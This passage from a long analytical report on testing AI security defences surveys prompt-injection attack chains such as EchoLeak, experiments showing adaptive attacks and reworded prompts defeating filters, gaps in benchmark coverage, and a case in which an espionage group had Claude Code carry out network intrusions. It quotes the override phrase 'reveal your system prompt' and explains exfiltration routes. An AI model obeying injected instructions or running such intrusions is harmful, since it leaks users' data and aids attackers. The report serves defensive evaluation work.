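The boundaries between stages are no clearer than those between attack classes. Brodt and colleagues equate privilege escalation with jailbreaking, yet they also classify EchoLeak's automatic mixing of retrieved text as privilege escalation, while Reddy and Gujral classify the same step as excessive agency. The final stage is also very broad, covering theft, fraud, the running of hostile code and physical effects. In EchoLeak, it includes the image, the link and the Teams service, so a single control for that stage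 could block one of these routes and leave the other two open.

Two other papers compare stages with other ways of sorting attacks. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) divides an injection into components and finds that components and stages match many-to-many. *SoK* (2026) compares the kill chain with its own taxonomy of injection techniques, which does not cover reconnaissance or command-and-control. Stages and classes therefore describe different aspects of an attack, and a defender gains more from using both than from using only one.

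Stages describe combined attacks better than classes do, but they leave out threats that involve no malicious prompt. Promptware by definition begins with a prompt that exploits the model, which excludes the Postmark tool. It also excludes the models that broke into real organisations during tests, because no attacker had injected anything.

### What case reports leave out

Researchers publish the attack chains that work. Of the 30 highest-numbered case studies in ATLAS, MITRE marks 23 as exercises and 7 as incidents. Postmark is the only incident of the seven in which an attacker harmed users through the users' own agents, and it involved no injected prompt. This does not show that real thefts are rare, since they may go unnoticed or unreported. But there is much stronger published evidence that prompt-injection chains are possible than that criminals use them.

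Recorded attacks do occasionally fail. MITRE records malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI virus scanners, but the injection did not work on the models researchers tried. In an exercise against the coding tool Cursor, the tool asked the user before running the harmful command, which might have stopped the attack. Asking for approval did less in another exercise, where the web address in the coding agent's command looked legitimate. Sixteen people installed and ran the add-on used in that exercise within eight hours.

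The EchoLeak account contains some of the best evidence that controls work. The link filter removed ordinary links, the content security policy blocked the first image, and the SharePoint route depended on a suspicious invitation. A less patient attacker would have given up at one of these points, and nobody would have reported the attempt.

Suppose an attacker sends a company 10,000 malicious emails. The classifier blocks 9,900, later controls stop 99 of the rest, and one leaks a file. The case report on that leak would read the same if the attacker had sent only one email and it had succeeded. Readers could tell the two cases apart only if vendors published how many attempts each control stops and how many get past it to the next.

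## What defences do outside the category they were built for

A researcher without access to a vendor's records can still measure what each control stops by building a small application, switching on one set of controls at a time and running the same attacks against each version. Maiorano did this in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (June 2026) and counted the results by OWASP category. The experiment directly tests one-to-one pairing, because if each defence matched one class of attack, switching it on should stop every attack in that class and none in the others.

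### One set of controls at a time

Maiorano wrote four simulated applications that answer chat requests:

- One had no defences and leaked invented secrets when asked.
- One had a refusal filter, which compares each request with eight patterns typical of known attacks and returns a fixed refusal if one matches.
- One had budget controls: a cap on the length of answers, a list of permitted models with a single entry, and a limit of five requests per second from one address.
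- One had all of these, plus a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removes passwords and personal details.

The attacks were 17 scripted requests, called probes, in five categories of OWASP's 2025 list. A scanner sent each probe to several addresses within the application, so a single probe could produce several findings, which are recorded signs that an attack worked.

| OWASP category (2025 number) | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All controls |
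|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (LLM07) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Maiorano ran the whole test ten times and got the same counts every time. The simulated applications gave equivalent replies on every run, so the ten runs provide little more information than one.

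The version with budget controls has no filter, so the totals of 40, 25, 6 and 0 are not steps in a sequence. The drop from 25 to 6 compares two different defences, and a team that added budget controls to an existing filter should not expect the same gain.

Maiorano credits the filter with closing prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and the budget controls with closing unbounded consumption and sensitive information disclosure. But the budget column also has zeros for prompt injection and system prompt leakage. By these numbers, the budget controls (a cap, a list of models and a rate limit) closed four of the five categories, including two that depend entirely on the content of a request.

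### Why a speed limit seemed to stop jailbreaks

The scanner sent all 17 probes one after another, in one session and from one address. Some probes send many requests, and one sends ten within a second to test for unbounded consumption. After the fifth request in a second, the application rejected further requests. A jailbreak that arrived then got an error message, and the scanner recorded it as a failed attack. The tests for leaked secrets need several requests each, and this rate limit cut them off before the step that leaks the secret.

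Maiorano identified this cause. In a later test with 60 attack prompts, the versions with a speed limit at first seemed to block at least 98 per cent. When Maiorano slowed the requests to stay under the limit, as an attacker could, the budget controls blocked none of them.

Suppose the developer of the example assistant checks for data leakage with a script that makes eight quick requests, and the limit on requests per user stops the script at the fifth. The developer records that nothing leaked. A year later a colleague raises the limit because business customers keep hitting it. Data can now leak, but nobody repeats the leakage test because the change appears to affect only costs. Maiorano gives much the same warning about removing a rate limit for heavy users.

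Testers can avoid crediting the wrong control, with little extra work, by recording which one stopped each attack. In Maiorano's applications, the rate limit and the filter return different responses, so testers can already tell which of the two blocked a request. Testers can also run each category's attacks with the unrelated controls switched off.

Maiorano's claim that only the full set of controls closes the excessive agency category needs a similar correction. The probes check whether a visitor can reach the list of tools without logging in, and only the full set has a login, so the login alone would probably have been enough. A login would not protect the example assistant, whose owner is already logged in when the stranger's email arrives.

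The refusal message also caused false alarms. On the fully defended version, the scanner reported 37 ordinary web flaws, most of them from a detector that mistook the refusal message for evidence of a successful injection into ordinary software. A team that tracked only the overall total would have seen it fall from 78 to 37 and might have concluded that half the problems remained.

### A filter that fits its test

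The refusal filter stopped all six prompt injection probes. When Maiorano tried it on a larger set of 20 prompts from the same category, it blocked four. After a language model had reworded each prompt five times, the filter blocked five of the 100 new versions. For system prompt leakage, it blocked two of eight original prompts and none of the 40 reworded ones.

The filter scored perfectly on the first set because it faced roughly the attacks it was written for. Five of the six probes use tricks that also appear among its eight patterns. All six were typed directly into the chat, although OWASP's category also covers indirect injections like the logo email.

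The fall in the detection rate from 20 to 5 per cent is partly due to the study's design, because Maiorano told the rewording model to avoid the original trigger words, which the filter relies on. The starting rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 originals (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 42 per cent). The more useful result is that 16 of the 20 originals got through without any rewording. This filter is named for prompt injection and would fill that row in a security plan, but it would catch few prompt injection attacks.

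Two of Maiorano's other conclusions are weaker than they look. One is that budget controls resist rewording, which rests on their block rate not falling after the rewording, but that rate was already zero and could not have fallen. A rate limit does ignore wording, but we know that from how it works, not from this test.

A fifth application put the full defences in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It blocked the same number of prompts as the filter alone, and Maiorano cautiously concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. But the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's stock phrase or an error code, so a refusal in Gemini's own words would have counted as a successful attack.

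The design also can't show whether defences strengthen or weaken each other. A rate limit might make a filter more effective by slowing an attacker who keeps rewording a prompt. To find out, Maiorano would have needed a version with only the filter and the budget controls, but the full version also has a login and a scrubber. Testing every combination of its six controls would take 64 versions (2⁶). Maiorano acknowledges the limitation and suggests testing a well-chosen fraction of those combinations.

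These results come from applications whose weaknesses Maiorano also wrote. The unprotected application, for example, reveals its system prompt whenever a request contains the word "verbatim". The experiment is good evidence that a control can affect a category it wasn't meant for, but it is not a reliable measure of how often that happens in real products.

### How well defences work in their own category

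A filter with eight patterns is crude, and much more sophisticated defences have been published. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The developers of these defences had mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or against weak automatic search. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. In their automated versions, a program proposes a text, scores the defended system's response and tries to improve the most promising attempts. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

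| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers steer the model back to the intended task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training | Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate model labels text safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
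| Secret checks | A hidden test reveals whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

The high success rates describe what a persistent attacker eventually achieves with many attempts and plenty of computing power, not the chance that a single malicious email works. In the tests of filters, the attacking program also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a vendor could hide. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker can break a defence at all, whereas a company also cares how much that costs.

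People were still better at this than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time.

The filters failed because many of the successful texts contained nothing plainly malicious, so a filter could catch them only by also flagging a good deal of legitimate text. The logo email poses the same problem. Combining several filters did not solve it, which is what one would expect if layers tend to miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

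These results cast doubt on replacing a weak control against prompt injection or jailbreaks with a better one of the same kind, which is the usual remedy. The defences used four quite different approaches, and all of them failed. A defender then has to look to other parts of the plan for protection.

### Retests in 2026

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence set-ups, trying to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was a check in ordinary application code, which examined each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

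That check does nothing to prevent prompt injection. In OWASP's terms it belongs under sensitive information disclosure or improper output handling, so the best defence against these injections came from a different category. The task was also fairly easy, because code can look for a secret that the developer knows in advance and no user should see. The contract number in the logo email is harder to protect this way, because the assistant's owner is entitled to see it.

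*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also retested defences and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7 per cent of the time on average and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8 per cent, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time, well below the 71 to 96 per cent that Nasr and colleagues reached. The two studies used different models and attackers, so it is hard to say which result is closer to what a company would face.

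Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since measured how much an attack's success depends on the attacker, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for its user and the last tool's reply contains planted text. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls an unrelated tool with the details the attacker wanted. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and a limit of 320 attempts per scenario. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' outside defences to measure the resistance of the models themselves.

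Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of the seven models they tested, but its score varied a good deal:

| Model used by the attacker | Attempts allowed | Scenarios Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 99% to 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

With the strongest attacker and all 320 attempts, the other six models resisted at most 10 per cent of the scenarios. A company that tested only with the weaker attackers would have concluded that the problem was solved.

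Kurakin and colleagues planted harmless requests, such as logging a blood pressure reading, to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, not whether it recognises harm. A model might resist harmful requests better.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Gemini 3.6 Flash's outside defences switched on. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an earlier published attack succeeded in 2. The scenarios and the attacking model differed from those in the larger test, so we can't tell from the low success rates how much the outside defences helped. They conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone.

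A failed adaptive attack doesn't necessarily show that a defence is strong. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new training defence, reports trying one, but in most set-ups the attacking program's score never rose above zero, so it had no signal to show which attempts were more promising. The paper therefore claims resistance only to fixed attacks and leaves adaptive ones as an open question. More papers should report their results this way.

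### When one defence undermines another

A defence can also do its job well and make a different problem worse. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan collected many examples in a 2024 survey, *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge"). The survey mostly concerns classifiers, but its explanation of these interactions has influenced later work.

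They suggest that overfitting and memorisation are shared causes of many of these side effects. A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when its answer for that record depends on having seen the record in training. Many defences change how much a model overfits or memorises, which can make other attacks easier or harder.

Adversarial training, a defence against altered inputs, can make a privacy attack easier. Suppose a hospital uses it to train a classifier on patients' scans, so the classifier also has to fit altered versions of each scan. This gives some scans more influence over the model, which widens the difference between how it behaves on scans from its training data and on new ones. An attacker who obtains someone's scan can use that difference to work out whether the person was a patient there, an attack called membership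 inference. More training data reduces the effect, and a larger model increases it.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan also used the explanation to make two predictions about pairs that nobody had studied, and experiments supported both. The reasoning is that if a defence increases something that helps an attack, such as the difference in behaviour between old and new records, the attack should get easier. But several factors often conflict, so the method still depends on expert knowledge to judge which matters most.

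In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) examined which defences a developer can use together. Under an existing rule of thumb, two defences are compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). But such defences still conflict when the later one removes a weakness that the earlier one depends on.

To help prove later that a model was stolen, its owner can watermark it by planting marked pictures with deliberately wrong labels in the training data. The model learns to give those wrong answers, and a stolen copy should give them too. This is technically data poisoning, used for a good purpose. Adversarial training reduces the effect of the planted pictures, which weakens the watermark. A security plan would list watermarking against model theft and adversarial training against altered inputs in separate rows, without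 showing that the second damages the first.

The researchers' own method, Def\Con, checks for this kind of conflict and for cases where two defences act at the same stage and the later one overwrites the earlier one's changes. They compared it with the rule of thumb using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method gets right.

| Pairs of defences | Def\Con | Different-stages rule |
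|---|---|---|
| 8 from earlier research | 90% | 40% |
| 30 that the researchers tested themselves | 86% | 36% |

Three of the eight earlier pairs were real conflicts, and the rule of thumb missed all three. The 30 new pairs are the better test, because the researchers had used earlier work to design their method. They tested only classifiers for images of clothes and faces, and left out pairs in which both defences act during training. They checked whether each defence still worked, but not whether the model became less accurate.

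### Side effects in language models

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in 32 language models. Each model had a defence against one kind of risk (unsafe output, bias or loss of privacy), and they measured whether the other two risks had changed. They had applied the defence themselves to 18 of the models, and other researchers had published the remaining 14.

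| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended by Meng and colleagues | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| Published by other researchers | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Risks that a defence was not built for rose in half of the comparisons and fell in about a quarter. The study found 128 clear changes, whereas chance alone would produce about eight at the threshold it used.

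It was hard to predict whether a defence would help or harm outside the category it was built for. One method of safety training made judgements about privacy 28 per cent worse in one base model but 9 and 3 per cent better in two others. Developers therefore can't assume that a side effect reported for one model, or the absence of one, will carry over to another.

Some side effects also appeared only under a stronger test. After one defence trained a Mistral model to forget harmful knowledge, the model was no more willing than before to answer direct requests for private information. But when the researchers tried to extract real email addresses from its training data, their success rate rose by 60 per cent.

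Any further training might disturb a model, so Meng and colleagues took four cases where a defence had raised a risk and trained models on school mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, but only by about a third as much as with the defence. The defences therefore seem to account for most of the increase in risk in these cases.

In seven cases they also looked inside the models for an explanation. They found neurons, the small computing units of a network, that push the targeted risk and the other risk in opposite directions. In five cases, they offset between 35 and 196 per cent of the unwanted increase by keeping these neurons' settings fixed while training the defence. A figure above 100 means the risk ended up lower than before the defence. The researchers regard these neurons as one possible cause among several.

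The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and old by the standards of late 2026. The five runs behind each comparison varied only the random choices a model makes when it writes an answer, so retraining the same defence might produce different side effects. Meng and colleagues also left out filters and other controls outside the model. These don't alter what a model has memorised, but they can interfere with each other, as the speed limit did in Maiorano's experiment.

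The example assistant's safety training is the control most likely to have hidden side effects of this sort, because it changes the model itself. The developer's plan has six attack classes and six controls, which makes 36 pairs. A team that tests each control only against its own class covers six of them. The team could cover most of the other 30 without new attacks by rerunning the existing tests whenever someone retrains the model or changes a limit.

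## How benchmarks and coverage scores repeat the gaps

Rerunning existing tests helps only with threats that somebody has written a test for. Most teams write tests the way they choose controls, by working through a list of attack classes. They find or write some tests for each class, then report a *coverage score*, which is the share of classes that have at least one test. Security companies calculate a similar score for their products, the share of known attack techniques that a product can detect.

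The example assistant's plan lists six attack classes, so a developer with a set of tests for each can report coverage of 6 out of 6, or 100 per cent. The misread date doesn't lower the score, because an unlisted threat isn't counted in either number. The price list with the false account number doesn't lower it either, because both classes it might belong to have tests, though neither set would catch it. The logo email also leaves the score unchanged, because it involves only classes that have tests.

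Suppose the developer notices the misread date and adds misinformation as a seventh class. The score drops to 6 out of 7, or 86 per cent, although the assistant is as safe as before. Anyone whose manager watches the score therefore has a reason not to add missing classes to the list.

### Six benchmarks on one grid

Researchers often test models with benchmarks, or shared sets of test cases. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, the May 2026 audit by a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines which attacks the public benchmarks collectively cover. The team used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, then merged the 6,366 mentions into 2,521 groups because the same attack can appear under different names. One well-known attack had 29 names across 376 papers. The team then built a taxonomy of 507 attack types, including 106 that none of the papers mentioned.

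A grid sorts the attack types into four rows by the attacker's target and six columns by technique. Each technique is defined by the defence that would neutralise it. For example, "disguise" covers attacks that would fail against a model able to decode every cipher and odd spelling. "Model internals" mostly covers interference with the model's workings while it writes an answer.

The table gives the number of attack types in each cell. H marks the cells that HarmBench tests, and A marks those that InjecAgent and AgentDojo test.

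| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past safety training | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (A) | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (A) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

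HarmBench uses 18 attack methods to try to make models produce harmful output. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) plant instructions in what an agent's tools return. Together the three cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if we leave out the two that HarmBench covers only in passing. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no cells, because they test ways of getting past safety training by disguise or persuasion.

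Two of the three main benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover the same two cells in the researchers' table, although the researchers write that no two benchmarks share a cell. The third, HarmBench, shares no cell with either. A developer who wants to test both refusals and injections therefore needs at least two benchmarks, and neither shows what happens when an attacker combines the two kinds of attack.

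### Cells that need a combined attack

Five cells contain no attack types. The researchers attribute three of these to gaps in the papers they collected. They argue that the other two are empty because an attack there has to defeat two defences.

Jailbreak and injection benchmarks both miss the use of indirect injection to get past safety training. The planted text must first get the model to treat a stranger's words as instructions, and then to do something it has learned to refuse. HiddenLayer's exercise against OpenClaw combined an injection with a jailbreak in much this way. Jailbreak benchmarks don't test the first step because the tester types the request directly, as a user would. Injection benchmarks measure whether an agent takes an unauthorised action or leaks data, not whether it produces text that its safety training forbids. A model could do well on both kinds and still be vulnerable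 to a jailbreak hidden in an email.

The other cell covers the theft of information through images or sound. A picture containing the words "reveal your system prompt" gets past a filter that reads only text, but the attack works only if the model also treats those words as an instruction. A test of the filter alone would stop once the picture got through, and a test of the model alone might use typed text, which the filter would have caught.

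The shape of the grid adds to the problem. Each column stands for one defence and each attack type goes in one cell, so the grid has one-to-one pairing built into it. An attack that defeats two defences has to go under one of them or into a cell that looks empty. The taxonomy behind the grid has only two types explicitly reserved for combinations, one for composite jailbreaks and one for composite injections. (Some other types, such as those that work over several turns of conversation, also involve more than one step.)

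The cell for stealing information by indirect injection contains no attack types, even though two benchmarks test it and both EchoLeak and the logo email belong there. The researchers call this a gap in their collection, but it seems more likely that such attacks were placed in the cell for hijacking tools, since an agent that sends out a file has also misused a tool. Either way, a reader who used the attack counts to decide what to test would skip the cell that matters most for an email assistant.

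### Is coverage 25 or 80 per cent?

Coverage is 25 per cent when measured by cells (six of 24) but about 80 per cent when measured by attack types (409 of 507), because the cells differ greatly in size. The researchers prefer the lower figure. They argue that a small cell may only show that few people have studied the problem, and that a company facing attacks that run up its computing bill gains nothing from another jailbreak test.

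That argument is right but limited. The 25 per cent figure treats every cell as equally important, which is also hard to defend. For example, some attacks on model internals require access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which an outsider attacking the example assistant wouldn't have. Neither figure estimates the share of real attacks that the benchmarks would catch.

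The higher figure is also less robust, because it counts two cells that HarmBench covers only partly. Without them, the covered cells hold 278 types, and coverage falls from about 80 to 55 per cent. Even in the remaining cells, most types go untested. HarmBench has about ten methods in the cell for disguise, where the taxonomy lists 125 types, and one success or failure there is weak evidence about the other 115 or so.

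The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the attacks and sort nearly all of them. Human reviewers accepted 92 per cent of a sample of 200 classifications, but only 11 of 15 in the information disclosure category. Two experts independently sorted 115 attacks and chose the same cell for 86 per cent of them. These errors affect the 80 per cent figure more than the 25 per cent one, because people placed the benchmarks on the grid by reading their documentation.

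All the papers came from one database, which doesn't publish its criteria for including them. To check its coverage, the researchers took 26 attack papers cited in an independent survey and found only 8 of them in their collection, although other papers in the collection mentioned the techniques from the missing 18. The researchers left out attacks on training, such as data poisoning, so several of OWASP's categories can't be placed on the grid.

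The six benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and companies' private tests may cover more. The audit also leaves out STAC and MT-AgentRisk, which do test sequences of steps. It therefore shows only that six well-known public benchmarks leave most of the grid empty.

### Attacks that leave the answer correct

None of the six benchmarks covers any cell in the row for disrupting a service. Adding more prompts would not fix this, because the benchmarks score what a model writes or does, and such an attack can succeed even when the model's answer is correct.

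In an attack called OverThink, the attacker plants decoy puzzles in a document that the model retrieves, and the model works through them before answering the user's question. The answer is just as good, but the model generates up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, which the application's owner usually pays for. In another attack, ThinkTrap, five requests a minute were enough to cut a service's throughput to 1 per cent of its capacity.

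If a stranger emailed such puzzles to the example assistant's owner, the assistant would pass a benchmark that graded only the summary. A tester would notice the attack only by recording the tokens, time and money that each answer used.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, found a similar imbalance in research on models that companies sell as online services. They sorted 120 studies by security goal. Behavioural integrity, which means that a model follows its provider's policy and its legitimate instructions, accounted for 44.2 per cent. Three other goals together accounted for 13.3 per cent: keeping the service available at a bounded cost, delivering the model the customer paid for, and making outputs traceable. The real imbalance is probably larger, because Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies of behavioural integrity but tried to find everything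 on the neglected goals.

OWASP lists unbounded consumption among its ten risks, so a team that follows the list has at least a row for excessive costs. Delivering the wrong model is closer to an unlisted threat. A provider or reseller might quietly substitute a cheaper or compressed version, and a customer who sees only individual answers can't tell. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave answers with a different distribution from those of the model Meta had released. A coverage score measured on the original model might not apply to its replacement.

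They also describe an application with four different weaknesses at once. An instruction on a web page enters the model's input, and the agent sends private text to the attacker. Another customer of the same service works out the system prompt from tiny differences in response time, and a reseller swaps the model and overstates the bill. Testing for any one of these would reveal little about the application as a whole.

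### What "covered" has meant in ordinary security

Companies have used coverage scores for conventional computer systems for years, usually based on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Vendors advertise their scores, and consultants audit clients against the catalogue. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) tested what the scores meant for three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. These products search computer activity for signs of an attack using written rules, most of which are labelled with an ATT&CK technique.

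| Product | Techniques with any rule | Techniques with a rule the vendor rates high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 55% | No risk ratings |
| Splunk | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 48% | 26% |

About half of the techniques that Splunk and Elastic covered had only rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk. Analysts with hundreds of alerts to check are less likely to get to the ones these rules produce. The rules date from October 2022, so the percentages are out of date, but the method of calculating them is still in use.

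None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. For 21 of these, Virkud and colleagues judged that known detection methods didn't work well, often because they would raise too many false alarms. A vendor could still write rules for them and claim a higher score, but its product would be worse. Detecting another four required following a chain of events, which rule-based products often could not do. A defence plan that checks one event at a time has the same weakness against combined attacks.

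The technique labels were inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a named piece of malware, that at least two sets of rules covered. Vendors often labelled their rules for the same threat with different techniques, each of them defensible. Two products could therefore receive credit for different techniques even when they detect the same malware, or for the same technique when they don't.

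MITRE has since tried to fix the measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a method that divides each technique into "implementations", the distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use the schtasks command, a PowerShell script or a direct change to the registry. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its coverage is 2 out of 8, whereas an ordinary chart would show the technique in green, as covered.

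The method also scores each rule for robustness and precision. *Robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal that the rule detects. A rule that searches for a particular file name has little robustness, because the attacker can rename the file. *Precision* is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule can easily have one without the other. For example, an alert for every scheduled task would be hard to avoid, but normal activity would trigger it constantly.

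MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied the method in two case studies in 2026. In the first, it examined 144 publicly shared rules for Windows security logs and concluded that technique labels alone do not show how deep or good the detection is. In the second, it used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and showed that rules can cover a high share of the group's techniques while missing many ways of performing them. Some of the rules were also weak.

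Industry figures suggest the problem is widespread. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on research into 14,652 detection rules, of which 47 per cent needed fixing. The rules left gaps in one in three of the relevant ATT&CK techniques.

Feffer's method would transfer fairly naturally to language models. The developer of the example assistant could list the email text, attachments, pictures, calendar invitations and tool descriptions as separate routes and record which of them the filter examines, instead of ticking a single box for "prompt injection". This would show how shallow the coverage of a category is, but not what happens when an attacker combines two categories.

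### A complete mapping that misses the main difference

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, give an example of a list that covered every recorded action and still left out something important. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using Claude in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions, and every one matched something in ATT&CK. (This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had chosen accounts with enough detail to map and then looked for ATT&CK techniques in the summaries.)

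They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that added together the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. They then looked for what distinguished high scores from low ones.

Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score, with a correlation of only 0.28 after skill was removed to avoid comparing it with itself. In a simple linear model, skill would explain about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques did no better, with a correlation of 0.27, which matters for anyone who measures an attacker or a defence by counting entries on a list.

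The highest-scoring account belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which spied on government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The account scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had used. The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary hacking tools and let it run much of the attack. The agent explored networks, broke in, moved between computers and took data, deciding what to do next as it went.

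Guru and colleagues call this orchestration, and argue that it now distinguishes the most dangerous attackers from the rest better than skill does. An unskilled person with a good enough set-up can leave the skilled work to the model. ATT&CK has an entry for each thing the agent did, but none for an agent that links the steps and chooses between them. A defender could have a rule for each of the 30 techniques, and a perfect coverage score against this group, but no rule that recognises the sequence.

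The evidence for orchestration is weaker than it first appears, because it rests mainly on this one group. Across all the accounts, the strongest marker of high risk was lateral movement (moving from one computer to others inside a network), which has its own category in ATT&CK. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score also counts the model's contribution, so an attacker who hands the whole operation to a model will score high partly by definition. The data also includes only people Anthropic caught.

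Even so, the GTG-1002 case fits the finding from the experiments on divided tasks that the danger can lie in how the steps connect. Anthropic is building detectors for such patterns and is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could include them. A new entry for orchestration would help analysts describe these attacks, but a company could mark it as covered as easily as any other entry.

### Testing combinations without testing all of them

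Software engineers have an older method, *combinatorial testing*, for finding faults that appear only when several conditions occur together. They list the conditions and the values each can take, then choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. A stricter version covers every triple.

If a malicious email to the example assistant has six conditions with two values each, testing every combination would take 64 tests (2⁶). The six tests below include all 60 possible pairs of values from different conditions.

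| Test | Sender | Location of the instruction | Wording | Data requested | Way out | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stranger | Email text | Open command | Other mail | Link | At once |
| 2 | Contact | Picture | Routine request | Other mail | Link | At once |
| 3 | Contact | Picture | Open command | Private file | Link | Later |
| 4 | Contact | Email text | Routine request | Other mail | Image | Later |
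| 5 | Stranger | Picture | Open command | Private file | Image | Later |
| 6 | Stranger | Email text | Routine request | Private file | Image | At once |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations of their values. For example, in the sender and wording columns, a stranger gives an open command in tests 1 and 5 and makes a routine request in test 6, while a contact gives an open command in test 3 and makes a routine request in tests 2 and 4.

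A team that started with test 1 and changed one condition at a time would need seven tests, one more than this set, and would never combine a routine request with a private file. Test 6, the logo email, depends on that combination.

Covering every pair of values is not always enough, because an attack can depend on three. No test in the table has a contact asking for a private file to be sent out through an image. If the developer had exempted contacts from the filter, that attack might work and all six tests could still pass. Twelve well-chosen tests would cover every triple of values, far fewer than the 64 needed to cover every combination.

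The same approach works for defences. Six versions of Maiorano's application, instead of 64, would cover every pair of settings for its six controls.

The number of tests grows with the number of values each condition can take. If each condition has five possible values, covering every pair takes at least 25 tests (5²) and covering every triple at least 125 (5³). That is far fewer than the 9,765,625 possible combinations of ten such conditions, but 125 tests is already a lot if a person has to write each one.

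Language models require more test runs because they don't always respond the same way, so a single pass proves little. An attacker may also keep trying. If a team gave each of the twelve tests the 320 attempts that Kurakin and colleagues allowed their attacking agents, it would need 3,840 runs.

One control can also hide the rest of a test, as the speed limit did in Maiorano's experiment, so if the filter blocks a test, the tester should run it again with the filter off. The tester should also judge the result by whether any private data left the application, by any route, rather than by attack category.

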